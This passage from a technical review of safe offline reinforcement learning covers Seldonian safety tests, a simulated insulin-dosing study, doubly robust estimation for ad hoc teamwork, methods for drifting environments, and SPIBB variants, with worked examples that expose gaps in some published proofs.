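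Thomas and colleagues argue that the t-test is acceptable because medical researchers routinely rely on it for high-stakes decisions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* also checked the test on 100,000 samples from a skewed distribution, and its error rate stayed at or below about 5%. But that check concerned a lower bound on a quantity that is occasionally very large, where the t-test errs on the safe side. It errs on the unsafe side when used for an upper bound on rare harm.

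An offline learner also has to weight its runs, and the weighted values can be much larger than 1. If they can be as large as b, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound grows by a factor of b. With 10,000 trajectories and weights of up to 260, as in the earlier example of 20 crossings, that term alone is about 0.22. This is much smaller than Hoeffding's margin of 3.5 but still too large to certify a low collision rate.

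*High Confidence Policy Improvement* reduces the problem by capping large values at a constant chosen using a separate 5% of the data. Capping can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the capped average also holds for the true average. To use this for safety, one can score each run 1 if it was harmless and 0 if not, then compute a lower bound on the average score.

### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

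People with type 1 diabetes do not produce enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and many inject it before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which does damage over the years. Too much can make it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma and even death. A bolus calculator recommends a dose before each meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

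The carbohydrate ratio (CR) and the correction factor (CF) have to suit the individual. For someone with a blood sugar of 156 mg/dL, a target of 108 mg/dL and a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrates, CF = 12 and CR = 10 give a dose of (156 − 108)/12 + 60/10 = 10 units of insulin. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 11 units.

Thomas and colleagues assumed that a doctor allows a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15. For their simulated patient, this range includes near-optimal settings as well as some that often cause low blood sugar. The old policy draws a random pair from the range each day, and each day, with its three meals, is recorded as one run. The pairs must vary because the algorithm could not evaluate other settings from a log that contained only one pair. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal trials of such treatments.

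The candidates were 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original one. Within a candidate's range, all settings are equally likely under both the old policy and the candidate, so the importance-weighted estimate is essentially the average over the days whose settings fell inside that range. With 180 days of data, each candidate's estimate uses about 45 days. The researchers also used a second, imperfect simulation to reduce the noise in these estimates.

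Because there were only 27 candidates, the algorithm tested them all on the full dataset instead of splitting it. It divided δ = 0.05 into 28 equal parts, one for each candidate and one for the estimate of the old policy's harm. With 45 days per candidate, this makes the margin of the t-test about 1.8 times as wide as it would be for a single test. From the candidates that passed, the algorithm chose the one with the highest estimated return, a score that penalises both high and low blood sugar. The comparison method chose from the same 27 candidates by estimated return alone.

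Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment 200 times for each amount of data. The comparison method always returned a new policy. With little data, that policy often made low blood sugar more common, even though the return penalised low blood sugar. With about 75 days of data, it did so at most about 5% of the time. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned solutions in some trials after one month of data, frequently from about 75 days, and always after five months. None of its policies made low blood sugar more common.

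By the zero-failure rule, 200 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5%. This is weaker evidence for small datasets, since an abstention counts as a success. The five-month result is stronger because the algorithm never abstained there. The guarantee also added little delay in this case, because the algorithm started to return policies regularly at about the point where the comparison method had become mostly safe. But that point could be identified only by using the simulator. Without a test, a doctor with one patient's log could not tell whether 75 days was enough.

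The researchers also tried ten simulated adults and four definitions of harm, with 32 trials for each combination. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm's error rate stayed well below 5% throughout, while the comparison method frequently returned harmful policies. They present this as a proof of principle, not a treatment ready for patients. A real patient's response to insulin changes, for instance with exercise, but the test relies on future days resembling the recorded ones and on nobody having tampered with the records.

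### Objections and replies

To use the framework, someone has to express the harm as a number that can be computed from a recorded run. The researchers argue that this requires much less than knowing which policies are dangerous. Their UMass Amherst website, *AI Safety*, describes how a doctor could look through blood-sugar traces and mark the ones that fall too low. The algorithm then scores a marked day −1 and any other day 0, and limits how often marked days occur.

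Thomas and colleagues note that the framework does not protect against harms the user has not thought of. In their main experiment, the new policies reduced low blood sugar but increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which no constraint forbade. When they made high blood sugar the constraint instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. They checked the 27 candidates and confirmed that each one either broke the constraint or lowered the return, so abstaining was correct.

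A more technical objection is that the bound concerns an average over runs, so a policy could pass with many slightly better days and a few disastrous ones. If the user scores each run as harmful or harmless, the average becomes the probability of a harmful run, and small improvements elsewhere can no longer offset a few disasters. However, yes-or-no scores contain less information. In the diabetes study, the algorithm needed more data when the harm was time spent below 70 mg/dL than when it was a graded measure that also registered milder drops.

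A yes-or-no score also treats a mild incident and a fatal one alike. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of costs. It requires the new policy to be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given level of cost. This prevents the new policy from achieving a lower average cost by making rare catastrophes more likely. However, building the requirement into the training objective, as the paper does, is not the same as testing it on held-out data.

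The most practical difficulty is that the algorithm may abstain often. Suppose the limit on harmful runs is 2% and a candidate's true rate is 1%. The candidate needs about 270 held-out runs for an even chance of passing with Student's t, and about 2,100 with empirical Bernstein. These figures are for runs of the candidate itself, and importance weighting raises them. On a standard control problem where an underpowered car must climb a hill, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* found a better policy from 900 recorded runs with its finite-sample bound, or from 400 when it chose the candidate more carefully. Across its three test problems, approximate bootstrap bounds sometimes needed only 50 runs.

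Better inequalities can recover part of this loss. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that Maurer and Pontil's interval is about 11% longer than necessary in large samples at δ = 5%, because of how their proof divides δ between the average and the variance. Correcting this would reduce the data needed by roughly a fifth. The rest of the loss is harder to avoid. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that guarantees on expected harm are tighter on average than high-probability guarantees, but permit occasional violations. It also argues that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that someone else has trained. An operator can still run the safety test on such a policy, but the test can only accept or reject it, while regulating the policy would mean adjusting it until it complied.

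### The same test for language models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the test to language models trained on people's judgements of their answers. They train one model to score an answer's helpfulness and another to score its harm, using separate judgements for each. They then train the language model to be helpful under a deliberately strict limit on harm, and test it on held-out prompts with Student's t. The language model can answer these prompts directly, so the test needs no importance weights. In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 10%, every candidate passed and none was unsafe on a large separate set of prompts. Thirty trials without an error are barely enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 10%. The guarantee applies only while users send the same kinds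 of prompts as before. It also limits only the average score from the harm model, so it does not cover harm that this model fails to recognise.

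## Choosing a reliable policy for work with unfamiliar teammates

Only one agent acts in the insulin example, but a collision in the warehouse depends on what all the robots do, and the operator can change only one of them. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with agents that one neither controls nor has trained with. Zorzi and colleagues apply the Seldonian safety test to this problem. Their algorithm takes a set of ready-made policies for the ego agent and uses recorded runs to estimate how each would behave among the teammates. It then selects the policy with the highest estimated return from those that pass the test.

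### What the operator supplies

The algorithm needs four things:

- recorded trajectories with the joint actions, together with the behaviour policy that the ego agent followed in each
- a finite set of ℓ candidate policies for the ego agent
- the number of teammates and a list of possible teammate types, where a type is a complete policy, such as that of a cautious robot or a fast one
- one or more measures g of desirable behaviour, each with a failure probability δ

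The algorithm adds up a score for each step of a run, and g(π) is the expected discounted total under policy π. A policy counts as reliable if g(π) is at least a threshold d, so a higher g is better, unlike in the insulin example. To limit collisions, an operator could score each collision −1 and set d to −0.01.

The algorithm splits the recorded runs into two parts. It fits a model of the teammates and the environment on one part, then uses the other to estimate g and compute a lower bound for each candidate. If no candidate's bound reaches d, the algorithm returns no policy.

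The algorithm tests all ℓ candidates on the same runs, so it tests each one at level δ/ℓ. This keeps the total chance of error within δ and lets the algorithm pick any candidate that passes. The empirical Bernstein bound widens only a little when there are few candidates. With four candidates and δ = 5%, its main term becomes about 17% wider.

### Why the teammates drop out of the weight

If the teammates choose independently of the ego agent, the probability of a joint action is a product of the ego agent's part and the teammates' part. The importance weight at one step is then

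w = [π_ego(a_ego | s) × π_team(a_team | s)] / [π_b(a_ego | s) × π_team(a_team | s)] = π_ego(a_ego | s) / π_b(a_ego | s)

Here π_b is the ego agent's old policy. The teammates' part cancels if their behavior does not depend on the ego agent's choice of policy and does not change after the recording. These are the two assumptions from the first section, which Zorzi and colleagues call independence and stationarity.

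Suppose a teammate went at a certain crossing with probability 0.2 and otherwise waited, and a collision occurs whenever both robots go. After a software update, the teammate goes with probability 0.6. The correct weight for a recorded run in which it went now includes a factor of 0.6/0.2 = 3, but the algorithm still uses 1. It therefore underestimates the collision rate at that crossing by a factor of three, however many runs the log contains.

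### Adding a model without depending on it

Even with the teammates gone, the weights still multiply along the run, so the estimates vary widely. Zorzi and colleagues reduce this variation with the doubly robust estimator from *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. It combines the weights with a fitted model's predictions. For a single step the estimate is

V̂(s) + w × (g − Q̂(s, a))

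Q̂(s, a) is the score that the model predicts for the recorded action, and V̂(s) is the average of these predictions over the actions the new policy would take. The estimate starts from the model's prediction for the new policy and corrects it by the weighted prediction error on the recorded action. For longer runs, the same formula works backwards from the last step:

estimate from step t = V̂(s_t) + w_t × (g_t + γ × estimate from step t + 1 − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

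The robot in the earlier example used to go or wait with probability 0.5 each and will now go with probability 0.66. If going scores 0.8 and waiting scores 1, the new policy's true average is 0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 1 = 0.868. The table shows the estimate from one recorded run for three models.

| Model's predictions for going and waiting | Estimate if the run has a "go" | Estimate if the run has a "wait" | Average |
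|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (plain weighting) | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.868 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 (slightly wrong) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.868 |
| 3 and 3 (badly wrong) | 0.10 | 1.64 | 0.868 |

The estimates average to the correct value in every row. Weighting converts the old policy's action frequencies into the new policy's, so the average of w × Q̂ over the recorded actions equals V̂. The estimate adds V̂ and subtracts w × Q̂, so the model's contribution averages to zero. A good model narrows the spread of the estimates, and a bad one widens it.

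This works only if the behaviour policy's probabilities are correct and the model is trained on separate runs from those it helps to score. The method is called "doubly robust" because it is also unbiased if the model is perfect, even when the behaviour probabilities are wrong. An operator cannot count on a perfect model, so the warehouse's recorded probabilities have to be right.

Even a perfect model removes only the variation caused by the ego agent's choice of actions. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* proves that when nothing is known about the environment's structure, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than the doubly robust estimator with a perfect model. To the ego agent, the teammates' random choices are part of the environment, so the variation they cause remains.

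The same paper used the doubly robust estimator to choose policies in the underpowered car problem. The estimator led to much better choices than plain weighting, mainly because plain weighting could not be used to approve a policy that differed much from the old one. To check whether the estimator would let bad policies through, the researchers also supplied candidates trained to perform as badly as possible. With 5,000 runs and the same confidence setting, it was at least as safe as plain weighting.

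### Inferring the teammates' types

The teammates' policies cancel in the weights but return in the model. To predict the result of an ego action, the algorithm averages over what the teammates might do and where the joint action might lead:

Q̂(s, a_ego) = Σ over a_team of π̂_team(a_team | s) × [ g(s, a) + γ Σ over s′ of T̂(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) ]

Here a is the joint action, made up of a_ego and a_team. The algorithm fits π̂_team and T̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded data most probable. For T̂, these values are the observed proportions. If the log contains a joint action in a given state 40 times and 30 of those led to s′, the estimated transition probability is 0.75.

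For each teammate, the algorithm selects the type that assigns the highest total log-probability to that teammate's recorded actions. Suppose a cautious robot waits at crossings with probability 0.8 and a fast one with probability 0.3. If a teammate waited at seven of ten crossings, that record is about 22 times as probable under the cautious type as under the fast type, so the algorithm treats the teammate as cautious.

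If this guess is wrong, or if the teammate matches no type on the list, the predictions get worse and the estimates vary more, but the estimates remain correct on average. A poor guess should therefore lead to more abstentions rather than more unreliable policies. The experiments do not test this, because the list of types in all three included the policies that the teammates followed.

### Results in three simulated games

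Zorzi and colleagues compare their algorithm with a baseline that skips the safety test and returns the candidate with the highest estimated return. They also run the algorithm with per-decision importance sampling, which multiplies each step's score by the weight up to that step and uses no model.

| | Chain World | Blackjack | Level-Based Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| State-action pairs | 10 states, 2 actions per agent | 8,192 | more than 31,000 |
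| What g rewards | agents choosing the same action | agents choosing the same action | the return itself |
| δ | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Recorded episodes | 20 to 2,000 | 10 to 10,000 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Repetitions per dataset size | 60 | 80 | 30 |

In Chain World, the agents move one state forward if all of them choose action 0. If all choose action 1, they return to the start and receive a reward of 10. If they disagree, they stay where they are. Reaching the last state gives a reward of 100. A policy can earn a high reward but often disagree with its teammates, for example by choosing 1 when they prefer 0. The baseline chose an unreliable policy in 10 to 25% of the runs, depending on the amount of data, while the new algorithm never did. Using Student's t, the new algorithm returned a policy in about a quarter of the runs with only 20 episodes of data.

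The Blackjack game adds a teammate to the usual player and dealer. The two partners draw a card or stop only if they agree. Otherwise the turn passes and they receive a small reward, which can give them a reason to disagree. The researchers set the threshold so that only one of the four candidates was reliable. The algorithm needed at least 5,000 episodes before it began to return policies. It occasionally returned an unreliable policy when it used Student's t with very small datasets, but never when it used the empirical Bernstein bound.

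In Level-Based Foraging, players collect food items, some of which are too heavy for one player to collect alone. With 10,000 episodes and Student's t, the algorithm returned a policy in about 75% of the runs, and the empirical Bernstein bound did slightly worse. All the returned policies were reliable, but the baseline also stopped choosing unreliable policies at about 5,000 episodes, when the algorithm began to return policies consistently. Here g is the return, so once there are enough data to find the highest-return policy, that policy is also reliable. The experiment shows that the method can handle a larger game, but it provides little evidence about the value of the safety test.

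Per-decision importance sampling almost never returned a policy in any of the games, so nearly all of the method's usefulness comes from the model. The amount of data needed is still a concern in robotics. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that exact bounds on weighted returns need too much data to be used in fields like this, where data are scarce.

None of the 60 repetitions in Chain World produced an unreliable policy. By the zero-failure rule, this puts the error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, well within the δ of 15%. For Blackjack with the empirical Bernstein bound, 80 repetitions without an unreliable policy give an upper limit of about 4%. The 30 repetitions in Level-Based Foraging give a limit of 10%, which is too high to confirm a δ of 5%. The method abstained in many of the repetitions without an unreliable policy.

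The experiments are also quite different from the warehouse. None of the constraints measures physical harm. In the two larger games, the researchers trained the candidate policies in the games themselves, for a million steps in Blackjack and 20 million in Level-Based Foraging. They therefore tested whether the algorithm can choose safely among good and bad policies, but not whether an offline learner could produce a good one from the same log.

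The old policy also has to be quite random. In the two larger games, the ego agent's recorded policies followed a neural network but took a random action with probability ε. When ε was below 0.3, the algorithm returned very few policies and sometimes none. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the action that the network doesn't prefer has a probability of 0.05. A new policy that takes it with probability 0.95 has a weight of 19 at that step alone. An operator could collect better data by making the robots act more randomly, but in a warehouse this could cause the collisions that the test is meant to prevent.

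### Gaps in the proof

The empirical Bernstein bound that the algorithm uses requires estimates that are never negative. The doubly robust estimate can be negative because it subtracts the model's predictions, so Zorzi and colleagues add a constant to every estimate and subtract it again from the bound. Their Lemma 1 gives the constant as

L × (R_max + 2 V_max)

where L is the length of a run, R_max the largest score for a step and V_max the largest value that the model may predict. The proof in the supplement assumes that the importance weights lie between 0 and 1. But under the old policy the weights average exactly 1, provided that it covers all the new policy's actions. If none of them exceeds 1, all of them must equal 1, and the new policy acts just like the old one. For any other policy, some weights are above 1, and the constant can be too small.

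A one-step example shows how much this can matter. The old software drove straight through a crossing in 1% of runs, and the candidate always does. A run scores 1 if it is safe and 0 if it ends in a collision. Driving through always causes a collision, so the candidate's true average score is 0. The model, which was trained on few such runs, predicts 0.9.

A recorded run in which the robot stopped has weight 0, so its estimate is 0.9. A run in which it drove through has weight 100, so its estimate is 0.9 + 100 × (0 − 0.9) = −89.1. The average over both kinds of run is 0, as it should be. Adding the 3 from Lemma 1 still leaves the estimate for a drive-through run at −86.1.

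Now suppose the test uses 100 runs. There is a 37% chance that the robot stopped in all of them, which makes every estimate 0.9. If the operator caps the shifted estimates at 3.9, the empirical Bernstein formula then gives a lower bound of 0.56 at δ = 5%. The candidate always crashes, but it would pass any threshold below 0.56, so the error rate is at least 37% instead of 5%.

A constant of 90 would restore the proof for this example, but it would also require a higher cap, and the last term of the bound grows in proportion to the cap. With 100 runs, that term alone would be about 8, although the quantity being bounded lies between 0 and 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 7,800 runs. Per-decision importance sampling needs no constant, because plain weighting of non-negative scores never produces a negative estimate, but this method almost never returned a policy.

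A second gap concerns clipping. In Blackjack and Level-Based Foraging, the researchers clipped the estimates to a plausible range to reduce their variance, citing *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. That paper cropped outliers only to compare the accuracy of several estimators within a reasonable number of simulations, not to compute a safety bound.

Clipping estimates from above lowers their average, which is harmless for a lower bound, but clipping from below raises the average and can make the bound too high. If the limits apply to each run's estimate, then in the crossing example a range of 0 to 1 turns −89.1 into 0, and the average rises from 0 to 0.89. More data would only bring the lower bound closer to this wrong average. Clipping also removes the estimate's protection against a bad model, since nearly all of the 0.89 comes from the model's prediction.

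The supplement also suggests clipping the model's predictions, which is safe if V̂ remains the exact average of the clipped Q̂. Clipping Q̂ and V̂ separately may stop their contributions from canceling.

Student's t needs no constant, but in the crossing example it fails in the same 37% of cases, with a lower bound of 0.9. Something similar may explain why unreliable policies passed the test in Blackjack with little data. The paper's formula for the margin, t√(s/n), is also wrong, probably because of a misprint. The standard deviation s should be outside the root, which gives t s/√n. With s = 25, the printed formula gives a margin one fifth as wide as it should be.

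The published proof does not establish the stated δ for the doubly robust version of the algorithm. This does not mean that the policies returned in the experiments were unsafe. With the empirical Bernstein bound, none of them was unreliable, though that evidence comes from simulations.

Some settings also depend on the operator's judgement. The researchers chose the thresholds d so that only some of the candidates were reliable, which requires knowing roughly how good each candidate is. An operator would have to derive d from a safety requirement instead, and a candidate only slightly better than d would need much more data to pass. The researchers also set the caps in the Bernstein bound by hand. An operator has to fix these caps before looking at the test runs or choose them on separate data.

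The method must compute Q̂ exactly for every state and action, which limits the size of the problems it can handle. Zorzi and colleagues tried replacing the exact calculation with neural networks and with XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, but without success. In principle, an inaccurate Q̂ reduces only precision. But without a usable approximation, the method cannot handle problems as large as the drone network, which has up to 10²⁴ states.

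### Teammates that learn or change

Even with a complete proof, the guarantee would hold only while the teammates keep their recorded policies. They may react to the ego agent during a run, as long as their rule for reacting stays the same and resets before each run.

A teammate that remembers earlier runs may learn over several weeks that the new policy never yields, and start to yield more often itself or avoid certain aisles. The log doesn't include these changes because it contains only the teammate's reactions to the old policy.

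No method can give a useful guarantee if the environment may change in any way, because past data could not then be used to predict the future. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, first consider limiting how much the transition probabilities can change from one run to the next. The resulting bound on the change in a policy's performance is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. If the transition probabilities in each state can shift by a total of just 0.001 per run, their theorem allows a policy's expected return to change by almost 10 between consecutive runs. They also give an example in which the change in expected return equals the theorem's bound.

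The SPIN algorithm extends the Seldonian test to policies whose performance changes over time, assuming that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. It uses importance weights to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past run, then fits a curve through the estimates and extends it to a future run. It does the same for the existing policy, and switches to the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's future performance is above the upper bound on the existing policy's. Each bound uses half of the allowed error probability.

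The algorithm computes the bounds with the wild bootstrap. It measures how far each past estimate lies from the fitted curve, flips the sign of each deviation at random, adds the deviations back to the curve and fits a new one. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could have varied by chance. Chandak and colleagues chose this method over the standard t-distribution because weighted returns are often skewed and their variance differs from run to run. They prove that the error rate approaches the stated level as the number of runs grows, but give no guarantee for a finite number.

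In one experiment, a simulated recommender system served a user whose interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method switched to a policy worse than the existing one. The target was at most 5%.

| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
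| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no drift did worst when the drift was slow. Fast drift makes the past estimates vary more, which widens the bounds, so the test keeps the existing policy. Slow drift is harder to notice in the data, so the test still passes policies that are about to become worse. An operator therefore can't assume the test is safe just because the other robots seem to change little.

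SPIN kept the error rate close to the target, though slightly above it when the drift was faster. The bootstrap is approximate, and SPIN also introduces error by reusing test data in successive tests to save data. Chandak and colleagues report that this reuse had a negligible effect compared with wrongly assuming no drift. SPIN lost some performance when there was no drift, because it allowed for a trend that did not exist.

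In the warehouse, a smooth trend might describe motors wearing out or batteries losing capacity, but not a software update, which changes a teammate's behaviour overnight. SPIN also requires that the ego agent's actions do not cause the drift, which rules out teammates that learn from the ego agent.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) addresses changes that the agent itself causes. In its example, a robot does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and lowers all future rewards. If each day of running lowers them by 1%, the reward for running falls below 8 after 23 days, while a robot that had always walked would still get 8. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep choosing to run, because running still earns more than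 walking on any given day.

A forecast based on past performance fails here even for walking. If the robot mostly ran during data collection, the estimated reward for walking declines over time, although the reward would have stayed at 8 if the robot had walked. The same problem arises with teammates whose habits formed in response to the old policy.

OPEN, a 2023 method, uses importance weights twice. It first estimates how the new policy would have performed in each past run. It then estimates how that performance would have changed from one run to the next if the new policy had been in use all along, and projects this change into the future. This requires that the environment always respond to a policy in the same way, and that a policy's current or recent performance be enough to predict its next performance. If the teammates are learning, the operator would have to assume that they always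 learn in the same way. OPEN's estimates of the pattern of change become accurate as the data grow without limit, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for the available log.

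## Improving an existing policy only where the data suffice

The safety tests in the last two sections accept or reject a whole policy. An operator who already has a working policy can instead decide action by action, changing the policy only where the log has enough records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) turns this idea into an algorithm called SPIBB. Its goal is safe policy improvement, which means finding a policy that, with high probability, is no more than a stated margin worse than the existing one.

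### The counting rule

SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state of the log. From the same counts it builds a model of the environment, in which the probability of each next state is its observed proportion. The operator chooses a threshold, N∧, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. If an action appears at most N∧ times in a state, the new policy takes it there with exactly the old policy's probability.
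2. The new policy gives all the remaining probability in that state to whichever of the other actions has the highest value in the model.
3. The algorithm recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats the first two steps until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the warehouse robot can wait, go or take a detour at a certain crossing, and the threshold is 20.

| Action | Records | Old probability | Estimated value | New probability |
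|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 90 | 0.6 | 5 | 0 |
| go | 45 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.9 |
| detour | 15 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.1 |

The detour has too few records, so it keeps its probability of 0.1. The other 0.9 goes to the better of the two remaining actions. The estimated value of the state rises from 6.0 to 7.2. An ordinary offline learner would always take the detour and expect a value of 9, based on only 15 records. If those 15 runs were lucky, SPIBB loses nothing compared with the old policy, because both take the detour one time in ten.

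The rule requires the old policy's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the method to cases where operators have to estimate them from the log.

### The theorem and its threshold

An earlier theorem from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) leads to a guarantee if every action has enough records in every state. Laroche and colleagues generalised it to logs where some actions fall short. Write ρ for a policy's true expected return and ρ̂ for its return in the model. Then

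Pr over D ( ρ(new) ≥ ρ(old) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

with the margin

ζ = 4V_max / (1 − γ) × √( (2/N∧) ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − ( ρ̂(new) − ρ̂(old) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is a limit on the size of any return. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the second subtracts the improvement the model predicts.

The square root bounds the error in the estimated next-state probabilities for any action above the threshold. It contains 2^|S| because the bound has to hold for every set of next states. The term is divided by 1 − γ because an error in these probabilities affects all later steps. For actions below the threshold, the proof treats each stretch of copied behaviour as part of a longer step. The log already contains such stretches, so the proof needs no separate estimate for each rare action. This works only if the old policy collected the data.

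If the model predicts no improvement, the threshold for a given margin is

N∧ = 32 V_max² / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ) × ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ )

The main test problem in the SPIBB paper is a grid of 25 cells with four moves, a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.95. The old policy has an expected return of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. If V_max = 1 and the operator accepts a loss of 0.1 with δ = 0.1, the first factor is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 24.9, so the threshold is about 32 million records for each action in each state. Reaching it for all 100 state-action pairs would take at least 3.2 billion recorded steps. With several agents, the operator would have to count joint actions, which are far more numerous.

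Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 10 and 20. At N∧ = 20, the first term of ζ is about 126. Returns in this grid cannot be negative, so no policy can be more than 0.4 worse than the old one. The first term falls below 0.4 only when N∧ reaches about two million. At the thresholds used in practice, the theorem therefore rules out no possible loss, and N∧ is a setting to tune, much like the penalty weight α in conservative Q-learning.

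The experiments still show that the rule prevents a real failure. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size and measured the average performance of the worst 1% of the resulting policies. A learner that optimised the model without the counting rule often produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that even a large log contained them only once or twice, and the learner exploited the resulting errors in the model. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe by this measure and came close to the best possible return on large datasets. It was less reliable when a random policy had collected the data. In that case, the worst policies performed worse than the old one when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had at most 20 recorded runs.

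Another experiment used a simulated helicopter whose position and speed vary continuously, so no state occurs twice. It replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the log contains, and the values with a neural network. Without the counting rule, the network's policy was on average clearly worse than the old one. With a threshold of at least 8, even the worst tenth of 300 runs improved on the old policy. The theorem requires a finite number of states and true counts, so it does not cover this version.

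### Reducing the data requirement

Much of the threshold comes from the term 2^|S|. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by splitting every transition into a series of two-way choices. If an action can lead to A, B or C, one can first estimate how often it leads to A, then how often it leads to B when it does not lead to A. The logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), which grows much more slowly with the number of states. For the grid, this lowers the threshold from 32 million to about 17 million. A more exact bound for two-way choices lowers it to about 12 million.

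The splitting takes place only in the proof, so an operator can run SPIBB unchanged. But Wienhöft and colleagues calculate that a problem with 100 states still needs over 10 million records for each state-action pair, which they call infeasible. In their own experiments, they too set the threshold by hand.

Larger savings require knowledge about the environment. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, consider problems where the same unknown probability applies in many places. For example, a robot's wheels might slip equally often in every aisle. Their algorithm pools the records of all actions that have the same probabilities and compares the total with the threshold. If all 100 combinations in the grid shared one set of probabilities, 12 million records would be enough in total, instead of 12 million for each combination.

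They also remove some actions before looking at any data. The rewards and possible transitions are enough to calculate the best and worst return that could follow each action. If the best case for a detour is worse than the worst case for waiting, no optimal policy takes the detour, so its missing records do not matter. Together these techniques made SPIBB more data-efficient by several orders of magnitude with the same guarantee. But the guarantee now also depends on the shared structure. If the floor in one aisle is oily, pooling its records with those from other aisles gives a wrong estimate that more data will not correct.

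Computing the SPIBB policy in large problems is a separate obstacle. Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, in *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, approximate it with tree search, which saves computing time but does not reduce the number of records the theorem requires.

### Which variants keep the guarantee

Copying the old policy exactly is restrictive, so researchers have relaxed the rule in several ways. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) examines which of the resulting algorithms still have a valid proof.

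| Variant | Treatment of poorly recorded actions | Proven guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Π_b-SPIBB (the original rule) | keep the old probability | yes |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | may become less likely, but not more likely | no |
| Soft-SPIBB | may change within a limited budget | no, the published proof fails |
| Adv-Soft-SPIBB | same budget, but the new choices must look at least as good as the old ones | yes |
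| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | only increases count towards the budget | no |

If the detour's estimated value in the crossing example were 2 instead of 9, the original rule would still take the detour one time in ten, while Π≤b-SPIBB would never take it. Laroche and colleagues found Π≤b-SPIBB safer than the original in most of their tests, although it has no safety proof. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which also has no safety proof, performed best of the family in the comparison by Scholl and colleagues.

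Soft-SPIBB comes from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). It multiplies each change in probability by an uncertainty e(s, a), which shrinks with the square root of the number of records, and limits the total in every state:

Σ over a of e(s, a) × | π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) | ≤ ε

The proof assumes that uncertainty grows by less than a factor of 1/γ, on average, from one step to the next. Scholl and colleagues refute this with the example of a state that leads at random to one of several end states. If the log contains 100 visits to the first state and 25 to each of four end states, the uncertainty doubles in one step, because √(100/25) = 2. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows an increase of only about 5%. For any γ above 0.71, two end states are enough to violate the assumption. On a standard set of random problems, they found no case with γ above 0.6 where it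 held throughout.

Their corrected version, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, also requires the new policy's choices in each state to be at least as good as the old policy's, judged by the average returns in the log. The loss is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible return. The proof requires independent returns, which rules out counting several overlapping stretches of the same run.

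As with the original rule, the settings that perform well are far from those that make the bound useful. On the random problems, where γ = 0.95, Adv-Soft-SPIBB performed best with ε = 2 and δ = 1. With these settings, the theorem allows a loss of 40 times the largest return, with a confidence of zero. Scholl and colleagues also tested settings that give meaningful bounds and concluded that such settings need huge amounts of data.

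### When the old policy is itself unsafe

Even a tight version of these guarantees would only compare the new policy with the old one. If the old software had a collision in 1% of runs, a new policy with the same return and collision rate satisfies the guarantee. The counting rule can also preserve dangerous behavior. If the old software occasionally drove through a busy crossing at full speed, but too rarely to reach the threshold, the new policy will do so equally often. As with the drones' reward, faster deliveries can offset more collisions in the return.

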